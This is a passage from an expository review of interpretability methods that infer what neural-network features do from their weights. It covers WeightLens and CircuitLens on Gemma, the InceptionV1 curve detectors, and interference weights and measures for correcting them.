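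The check matters because the outlier test lets through many accidental connections. If virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 1 in 740 would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so each earlier layer would add more than 20 false neighbours. In one case, WeightLens connected a feature for plant-dwelling insects, especially larvae, to a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and the check removed the unrelated tokens.

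A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which fires on forms of the word "all", shows why the method uses earlier features as well as tokens. The tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. A feature in layer 18 connects to it very strongly, and that feature's encoder vector matches "All", "all" and "ALL". The method uses this connection to label the layer-20 feature correctly.

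Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these weights with what the model did on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, and the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91. So the token drove the layer-20 feature on this prompt, even though comparing the encoder vector with token embeddings had pointed to "Penh" and "Gaulle". The results may differ because the prompt-specific calculation includes paths through attention heads, while the comparison with embeddings covers only the direct path.

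WeightLens uses a little activation evidence, since its last step records whether the feature fires on each candidate. This tests only part of the second assumption, because a feature that fires on an isolated token may not fire on the same token in some sentences.

### How the descriptions compare

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features in each of ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. They compared WeightLens with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from activating examples. One set came from Neuronpedia. The other came from a method called MaxAct*, which draws 15 examples from each feature's 1,000 strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens of text. The scores, which a language model helps to calculate, measure four things:

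- **Clarity:** whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature.
- **Responsiveness:** whether natural texts that match the description activate the feature more strongly than random ones.
- **Purity:** whether the feature fires only on texts that match the description.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

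Averaged over the ten layers, the results were:

| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens has the highest clarity because it lists specific tokens known to activate the feature, while descriptions written from examples tend to be too general. Its lower purity suggests that many features also fire on inputs its lists leave out.

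Faithfulness is near zero for all three methods, so these scores support claims about triggers but provide very little evidence about effects. Adding the tokens that a feature promotes left faithfulness at 0.04 and lowered clarity to 0.56. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness to redundancy in the model, because changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect. They suggest testing interventions on groups of features or whole circuits.

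The comparison also favours WeightLens because it can only include features that WeightLens could describe. The method found valid trigger tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features are hard for the other methods too, and their Neuronpedia descriptions score worse.

Most of the failures involve features that depend on context. According to Neuronpedia, one feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on Python code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. It has a strong and fitting connection from a layer-2 feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted". But neither word activates the layer-3 feature by itself, so WeightLens discards both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature and appears in many of its strongest examples. The resulting description is correct but leaves out the code. The connection from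 the layer-2 feature was a clue to the missing part, but nothing in the weights distinguished it from an accidental connection.

### Adding the context back

For features like this one, Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens, which combines activation evidence with the connections active on each example. It samples 100 examples from the whole range of a feature's activations and calculates which earlier tokens contributed to each activation through attention heads. It then hides the other tokens, so the explainer model receives only the tokens that activated the feature or contributed to its activation. The method can also continue the text and mark the new tokens that the feature helped produce.

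CircuitLens next groups the examples by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the feature's activation. Two examples that look similar can therefore end up in different groups if different parts of the network caused the feature to fire. An explainer model describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7.

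A feature in layer 12 fires on many kinds of people and things, with no general pattern visible in its activations. Once CircuitLens hides the irrelevant tokens, the remaining ones are often an earlier mention of the same thing, or a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature seems to fire on references to something the text has already introduced. Another feature, in layer 21, fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

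CircuitLens still depends heavily on its data. When it used the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct* and sampled from the strongest activations, its average clarity over ten layers was 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct* on the same features. With 24 million tokens and samples from the whole range of activations, CircuitLens's clarity was 0.43, the same as MaxAct*'s. Adding the tokens from WeightLens raised this to 0.51. A feature's connections make each example more informative, but researchers still have to find examples that activate the feature.

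### How many features line up with tokens

Liu and Deng used the weights to estimate how many SAE features have a clear connection to tokens. For each feature, they ranked all tokens by how well they matched its decoder vector and applied three tests. The top ten tokens had to have similar spellings, their embeddings had to point in similar directions, and the scores of the top 100 had to be concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoff for each test was the median score in one reference layer, two-thirds of the way through the model.

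On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which have little in common except their spelling.

The figure of about a quarter depends on the choice of cutoff. Because each cutoff is a median, no more than half of the features in the reference layer could pass. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs to the 25th percentile, about 50% of Gemma features passed, and at the 75th percentile about 10% did. They also used a language model to judge whether the top tokens had a shared meaning, and its judgments matched the test results for about nine features in ten. But they included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so this comparison doesn't show whether the two would match on borderline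 cases.

The pattern across layers is much less sensitive to the cutoffs. In Gemma, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises towards the end. Using encoder vectors instead of decoder vectors gives nearly the same curve, because Gemma has a single token matrix and its features mostly have similar encoder and decoder vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has two matrices, and its curves differ. The pass rate for decoder vectors climbs from near zero to over 50% in the last layer, while the rate for encoder vectors starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

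WeightLens also found fewer features with valid trigger tokens in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had especially few, although only about six of its features are active on any given token. Most features in that layer respond to very specific patterns that depend on context. GPT-2 small has no such dip. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use to represent word order, probably cause the dip by making the computation less linear.

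Features in the middle layers are the hardest to interpret from their connections because few of those connections lead clearly to tokens. Researchers have to infer these features' roles from other features, whose own roles may be uncertain.

### Features that direct attention

To look for features that direct attention, Liu and Deng calculated the attention score between every pair of features in a layer, for every head in the next layer. They converted the scores into shares of attention as if all the features in the SAE were competing at once. They then defined two types of feature:

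- A **query specialist** gives more than 95% of its attention in at least one head to just ten features.
- A **key hub** receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 10% and just under 1%. Some of the difference may come from the SAEs. Llama's SAE has 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma's, so each feature competes with more others. A larger SAE may also split one role among several features. If two features each carry half of a vector that affects attention, each gets half the score and may miss the threshold.

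These percentages describe what the weights make possible. On a real input, only a few hundred features might be active, so the competition for attention differs greatly. The calculation also ignores any effect on heads beyond the next layer. Still, it seems to reflect something real about the models. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between heads that attend only to nearby text and heads that attend to all of it. Liu and Deng found no such pattern in Llama.

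In Gemma, features that passed the token tests tend to participate less in attention than features that did not, although the two groups overlap a great deal. The same is true of the later layers of Llama. In Llama's early layers, however, features that match input tokens can participate more in attention than the others, so a clear connection to tokens does not rule out a role in directing attention.

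### Testing the predictions by ablation

A role inferred from weights is only a prediction, so Liu and Deng tested theirs by ablation. At eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 features that had passed the token tests. For each one, they ran the prompt on which the feature activates most strongly, set the feature to zero at its peak, and measured the change in the logit of the token it should promote most. They compared this with the change from ablating a control feature that had failed all three tests, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and was active at the same position.

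Across layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the features that had passed and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The feature that had passed produced the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Part of this gap was expected, because the token was the one that the first feature should promote, and the control had no particular connection to it. But the gap remained when Liu and Deng measured the change in the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. The median change was 0.02 to 0.38 for the features that had passed and at most 0.005 for the controls.

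A more serious problem is that Liu and Deng matched the controls to the tested features by decoder vector length but not by activation strength, which affects a feature's output just as much. The tested features were at their strongest, while the controls only had to be active, so some of the difference may come from stronger activation rather than a clearer connection to tokens. Liu and Deng also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so the results do not show directly that the features raised the logits they should raise.

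The same kind of test supports the predictions about attention. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern far more than removing a control did, with a median ratio between 43 and 2,161 depending on the layer. For key hubs, the median ratio was between 9 and 37, but the absolute effect was small. Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later positions by no more than about 0.003. These tests have the same weakness in the matching, and they measure changes in attention but not in the model's output.

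Ablation cannot test the claims about encoder vectors, because setting a feature to zero removes its output but does not show what made it fire. For those claims, Liu and Deng rely on the language model's judgement that the matching tokens belong together. That judgement does not establish that the tokens activate the feature. Checking this requires running them through the model that contains the feature, as WeightLens does.

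All of these ablations used the prompt on which the feature was most active. They are good evidence that the weights predict a feature's effects when it fires strongly on text of that kind. Applying the result to weaker activations or other kinds of text requires assuming that a feature's strongest activations are representative of the rest of its behaviour, as does interpreting a feature from its top-activating examples.

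## Curve detectors: one feature tested by both kinds of evidence

Researchers depend less on a feature's strongest activations when they test the feature in many ways and check the results against its connections. A team at OpenAI did this in 2020 and 2021 for ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. The team studied what activates the neurons, traced the weights that produce the response, and set the weights of a new network by hand to reproduce it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes the ten neurons as probably the best-characterised in the model. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, call the team's approach a promising template for explaining image classifiers.

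Researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect meaningful things. Most accepted that image classifiers detect edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect ears or faces. The team chose curves because they lie between the two.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in an image. A neuron therefore has many activations per image, one for each patch it covers. The ten curve detectors are in layer mixed3b (3b for short). Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

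### The seven arguments

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They call the last three (feature implementation, feature use and handwritten circuits) circuit-based. ImageNet, in the table, is the photograph collection InceptionV1 was trained on.

| Argument | Finding | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves | The neurons respond only to something that accompanies curves | Weaker triggers of another kind |
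| Dataset examples | ImageNet images that strongly activate the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation | A second trigger that is common in ImageNet | The real trigger is an object that usually contains curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | A simpler shape or the background explains the response | Shapes that nobody drew |
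| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts | Each neuron detects something different | What the shared trigger is |
| Feature implementation | The main incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | A second trigger with large weights behind it | A trigger that depends on many small weights |
| Feature use | Later neurons for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use the detectors as expected | Later layers ignore the neurons or use them for something unrelated | Further uses through smaller weights |
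| Handwritten circuits | A network with hand-set weights behaves much like the original detectors | The proposed method is too simple to detect curves | The original neurons also do something else |

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase a neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the method gives causal evidence about the trigger. The team also optimised for variety among the images, and the results were still curves. This is evidence against a second, equally strong trigger, but images optimised for the strongest possible response may provide little evidence about what causes weak ones.

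Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers its own orientation, and that any other triggers must be rare or weak. Nearly all of their seven arguments, including the handwritten circuit and the analysis of incoming weights, concern what makes the neurons fire. Only the argument from feature use concerns the effect of that firing, and none of the seven involves removing the curve detectors to see how the network's output changes.

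### One neuron on natural images

The team looked most closely at one of the ten neurons, 3b:379. It fires in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. Its average input before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually far from firing. The frequency of its activations falls exponentially as they get stronger.

The team sampled images from the whole range, not just the strongest examples. The strongest activations came from curves like those in the feature visualisation, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off orientation. Inputs near zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no arcs. The most negative inputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

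Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are photographs of clocks, so it could look like a clock detector. An activation is a single number for a whole patch, so it doesn't show which part of the patch caused it.

To find out what the neuron was responding to in the photographs, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight, which gives each earlier neuron's approximate contribution. The team then generated pictures that would activate those neurons in the same proportions. The pictures showed that the neuron was responding to the curves.

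Clocks may still activate the curve detectors more strongly than plain curves do. The detectors fire slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, which the team calls combing, and a clock face often has such marks around its rim. The team suggested that the network might have learned this preference from objects such as clocks and spoked wheels, or that combing might just be a by-product of a convenient way to build curve detectors. It did not decide between the two explanations.

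### Labelling images by hand

One member of the team labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. He took a fixed number from each band of 100 activation units and sorted them into four groups:

- **Curve:** a curve in roughly the preferred orientation, across most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
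- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations were highly selective for curves. But strong activations are so rare that the sampling heavily overrepresented them compared with ordinary use. In the full dataset, most images that activate the neuron do so weakly, and many of those contain no obvious curve.

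How much this matters depends on how one weighs weak activations against strong ones. The team multiplied each activation by its probability, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 10% of patches and 500 on 1%. The weak activations contribute 10 × 0.10 = 1 to the average, and the strong ones contribute 500 × 0.01 = 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

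That leaves 45% from images labelled as something else, which is a lot for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves. The team attributes the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some evidence supports this explanation. The labeller found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, partly because he began to see afterimages. Many of the attribution pictures the team made for images he had not labelled as curves revealed a faint curve.

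However, this check isn't fully independent, because the attribution pictures depend on the neuron's own incoming weights, and the largest of those form a curve. A picture might therefore show some curvature even if the photograph contained very little. Having a second person label the same images, also without seeing the activations, would have been a better test of the labelling errors.

### Drawn curves and their limits

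Clear curves are uncommon in photographs, so the team drew its own and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations more than the average ImageNet patch did. The drawings contained no clocks or other objects, so the clock explanation is very unlikely.

The drawings also show that the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would do, the team drew angles. A neuron responded most to the angle closest to its preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded off the corner. Colour and fill made little difference. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the general pattern but doesn't predict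 every response.

Drawn images can mislead too. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, responds to drawings of upward-facing curves and of curves at two other angles. In photographs, it fires on the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is closer to a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions than to a curve detector. The team needed natural images to find this out.

### Reading the method from the weights

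InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and 3b is the third. The network starts with Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes in a given orientation. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into lines and early curve detectors, and then into the curve detectors in 3b.

In 3b, the connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one.

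In a simplified example, five squares of the grid form an arch and have weights of 2, while the squares beside the arch have weights of −1. If the early detector has an activation of 3 on each square of the arch, it contributes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. If the same five activations instead lie in a straight row that includes two squares of the arch and three beside it, the contribution falls to 3 × (2 × 2 − 3 × 1) = 3, although the total activation is the same.

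Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve, so they suppress the later neuron. This may help explain why the early curve detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in 3b do not. When two neurons prefer slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two match better. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next, as expected if all ten use the same method.

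The weights suggest that combing comes from an earlier layer. Some neurons two layers before 3b respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and the network uses them to build the later curve detectors. This does not explain why training produced the preference.

Olah and colleagues made each of these grids by multiplying two sets of the network's weights together, because the signal first passes through a smaller set of intermediate neurons. They acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU, which can block the signal whatever the combined weights are. The attribution pictures for 3b:379 presumably have the same limitation, since they treat the neuron's input as a weighted sum.

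### Building the detectors by hand

If the team had understood the method correctly, they should have been able to write working weights without copying the originals. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that did this for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The resulting network has around 50,000 parameters. The program could set so many because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another.

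*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on synthetic curves, the hand-set neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. However, the hand-set neurons are less robust to differences in colour and texture, so the original network must do something that the simplified method leaves out.

The hand-set network is strong evidence that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves. It also addresses the general worry that a researcher can give a plausible explanation of a pattern of weights that would not actually work. But it cannot show that the original neurons do nothing else. If they also responded to a rare second trigger, a copy without that response would still match them on every drawn curve, because none of the drawings would contain the trigger.

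### Small weights and rare triggers

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Hamblin and colleagues raise this objection more generally. A diagram that shows a few connections leaves out all the others, and readers need to know how much of the neuron's behaviour remains without them.

Hamblin and colleagues removed connections from several image classifiers, including one from the Inception family. For 60 neurons in each model, they ranked the grids of weights leading to the neuron and kept between 99% and 0.1% of them. They then calculated how well the neuron's activations on 2,000 ImageNet images correlated with its original activations. In the later layers, a small share of a neuron's connections was generally enough to approximate its activations well, though the share needed differed greatly between neurons.

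Ranking connections by the size of their weights worked worse than ranking them by their estimated influence on the neuron. A large weight may connect to a neuron that barely affects the one under study. The better rankings required running images through the network, so even deciding which weights to ignore relied partly on activations.

The experiment used a random sample of neurons, so the results do not show how many of the curve detectors' connections are dispensable. Correlation is also a poor test for rare triggers. A trigger that occurs in one image in 10,000 would probably be missing from a sample of 2,000, in which case removing the weights that make a neuron respond to it would not change the correlation.

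Later experiments on the output units for whole categories suggest that the omitted connections are not simply noise. Andrade (2025) extracted sparse circuits that kept about 91% of the full network's accuracy (47.5% against 52.3%). *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports that a median of 5% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the original score on a related measure, and that with about 13% of connections the median score was 188% of the original. The abstract proposes that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways. If so, connections that look unnecessary for one category may protect the others.

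### Labels for the neighbouring neurons

Olah says in the talk that researchers can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons. A curve-shaped grid of weights means "looks for pieces of a curve" only if the neuron at the other end of the connection detects pieces of a curve. The team learned what that neuron detects mostly from feature visualisations and example images.

The weights still provide a check on these labels. If the labels in 3a were wrong, it would be a strange coincidence for the weights to form curves in the right places, with inhibition from the opposite orientations, and for the pattern to rotate correctly across the family. The team could also trace the connections back to the pixels, which need no labels. However, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes the first layer as mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors that are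 "messy" compared with those of other models.

Some neurons in the early layers had no usable label. Gorton later applied SAEs to these layers and looked at one such neuron, number 44 in the second layer. The SAE split it into several features, including brightness gradients in different orientations and colour contrast. Any connection from that neuron to a later one would be hard to interpret by itself, because it combines the connections of several features. Some of the small unexplained weights may be combined connections like this, although Gorton did not test that.

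Gorton's SAE also found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed, including features for several orientations that the ten neurons do not cover. *Zoom In* describes these neurons as covering all 360 degrees, but their responses to drawn curves leave gaps. The team knew of the gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, helped fill them. The SAE split one of these neurons, 3b:359, mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker double-curve feature. In SAEs trained with a stronger sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

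This suggests that the double curve neuron holds two features in superposition. But Gorton identified the features from activation evidence alone. Tracing the weights from the new features to the circle and spiral detectors would add the missing circuit evidence.

### Why the curve detectors were an easy case

The team had a good idea of what to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article on a less familiar family of neurons, points out that biologists had already found curve detectors in animals' visual cortex. It is also easy to guess how a network could build them from edges and why it would need them. Researchers rarely have such clear expectations about the features of a language model.

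Curves are also easy to vary. A computer can draw thousands that differ only in orientation and radius, but nobody has two equivalent parameters for a feature that fires on references to something already mentioned. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, and InceptionV1 has no attention heads, which would make the connections between positions depend on the input. Rotational symmetry reduces the work by a factor of about 50, because an explanation of one circuit also covers its rotated copies.

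Curve-detector neurons mostly have one meaning each. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. SAEs and transcoders reduce this problem in language models, but they introduce features that the network may not use as units.

Even under these conditions, the team spent months on the curve detectors, though it had expected to spend a week. At the time of Olah's talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The largest SAEs for a single layer of a language model have a hundred times as many features as InceptionV1 has neurons.

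## Why a strong connection may have no effect

The curve detectors' largest weights formed curves, so the OpenAI team could work out how the neurons detected curves by looking at those weights. Large virtual weights in a language model are less reliable evidence of what a feature does, because some of them connect unrelated features that overlap due to superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

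Suppose that a network has to pass three features on to a later layer unchanged, but has only two dimensions in which to store them. The arrangement with the least overlap spaces their directions evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The later layer reads each feature along the same direction, so the virtual weight from a feature to its own copy is 1. The virtual weight from feature 1 to the copy of feature 2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and every other pair gives the same result. Someone who looked only at these weights would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two, although the features are unrelated in the task.

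What the weights do depends on which features are active together. With activations of 1, the copies receive:

| Active features | Inputs to copies 1, 2 and 3 | Outputs after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative inputs and the weights of −0.5 have no effect. If two are active, each wrongly halves the other's output. If the features rarely occur together, these errors are rare and the network gains room for a third feature.

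With five features in two dimensions, some of the accidental weights are positive. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so each feature appears to excite its neighbours. The ReLU does not remove these positive inputs. Adding a constant of −0.31 to each copy would cancel them, but it would also reduce the correct output from 1 to 0.69.

Training cannot remove this overlap. If n unit vectors share d dimensions, the average squared dot product between different vectors is at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)), a limit called the Welch bound. For three vectors in two dimensions, the bound is 0.25, the square of the −0.5 dot products. For 100 vectors in 20 dimensions, it is about 0.04, so a typical accidental weight has a size of about 0.2. Researchers call a connection an interference weight if it results from this overlap and does not help the network's computation.

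### A model whose correct weights are known

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which connections are accidental. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore studied small networks for which they did know. They describe the results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them like experiments a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. Their first network is a larger version of the example above:

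h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ maps them back to 100. The network has to reproduce its input, so each feature should connect only to its own copy in the output. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and any weight between two different features is interference.

Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the output weights of two small language models, which suggests that those models also contain interference.

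Ignoring small weights doesn't always remove interference. Olah and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The language model studied by Bricken and colleagues has the same problem. Its feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, has real and accidental output weights of similar sizes.

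A further experiment suggests that some of the largest weights may be among the least relevant. The network had two groups of 100 features, and each input activated two features from the same group. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because an overlap between features that never occur together causes no errors, so training doesn't reduce it.

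Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference. The first compares each observed weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one a network would learn if it did not have to compress its features. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss (the network's prediction error) or leaves it unchanged. The two definitions can give different results. If an ideal weight is 1 and compression has reduced it to 0.7, the first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real because removing it would raise the loss.

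Interference matters most when researchers make claims about the whole model rather than explain its answer to one prompt. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so researchers can ignore most interference weights without identifying them. But a claim such as "only these ten features can activate this one" covers every prompt, so researchers have to decide which of the feature's other connections are real. Olah and colleagues say that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem, and that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to analysing a whole model.

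Applying either definition to every weight is impractical in a large model. A transcoder with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion pairs of features, and the second definition requires a separate test for each connection. Measures based on how often and how strongly features are active take less compute and gave promising results in the small networks.

Interference weights are still part of the network, and they could affect its behavior if an unusual input activates features that normally never occur together. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

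### Interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP block and calculated the virtual weights that connect tokens, positions in the text, features and output logits. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the model.

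In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Because the input and output are both tokens, a badly chosen feature cannot explain this odd connection.

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. A weight's **effectiveness** is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w that leads to a single output token, the formula is:

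effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activation of the source, p is the probability that the model gives to the output token, and the average covers all tokens in a large sample of text. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model gives the token a probability near zero. Suppose a source with an activation of 1 has a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001. Whenever the source is active, this weight adds about ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045 before averaging. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 adds ½ × 1 × 0.21 = 0.105, which is more than 200 times as much, although the weight is only a third as large.

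Effectiveness does not show whether a weight improves the predictions. For that, they use **helpfulness**, the average increase in the loss when they remove the weight. For a weight to a single output token, the change in the loss at each position is:

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the output token is the correct one
log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) if it is not

"utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so only the second line applies to its weight. The expression is negative for any positive weight, so removing the weight always lowers the loss. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and the researchers needed about a billion tokens to estimate their average effects.

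The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" and "E" first and drops "utions" from the top ranks. Sorting by size sometimes works. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, which are very helpful for inferring what the feature does. But a feature that fires on the endings of European words, especially French ones, has its largest weights to Arabic script.

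In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The percentages also cover weights of every size, so they don't show what share of large weights are interference.

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier examined large weights in an 18-layer model. They recorded which features were active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this sample. They call this only suggestive, because the features may be active together in rare cases that the sample didn't include.

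The harmful weights in the small model do relatively little damage. In the random sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same kind. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed only among the moderately effective ones.

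### When other inputs cancel a connection

One feature in this model shows that large weights can be misleading even when they affect the feature's input. It fires strongly on line breaks in computer code, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, which might suggest that it detects how far into a document a token is, while the line-break token has only a weak positive weight.

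Information about position also reaches the feature through attention. Turner and colleagues compared the two position inputs and found that when one rose, the other fell by nearly the same amount. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needed to fire. Together, the two sets of strong connections therefore had almost no influence on when the feature fired.

The feature instead relies on attention to recognise that the text is code. That signal is about equally strong on line breaks and on other whitespace, such as runs of spaces. The other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, so the signal is usually too weak to activate it there. Searching for the feature's trigger among its largest positive weights would have missed both the line break and the inhibition that makes the feature selective. Sorting by effectiveness put both near the top.

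Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, for a model with a single layer. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make the model readable. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, because the same computation can involve many connections in one set of units and few in another.

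### Correcting the weights with activation data

Calculating effectiveness or helpfulness for every connection is too expensive in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source feature i and a target feature j with virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, it is:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢ × aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activations, and E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. It is zero if the two features are never active together, however large their virtual weight is.

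For example, suppose that a target has an activation of 2 on ten tokens and is inactive everywhere else. Source X has a virtual weight of 0.9 to the target and source Y has a virtual weight of 0.2. X has an activation of 3 on one of the ten tokens, and Y has an activation of 3 on eight of them:

- TWERA of X: (1 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 2) × 0.9 = 0.27
- TWERA of Y: (8 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 2) × 0.2 = 0.48

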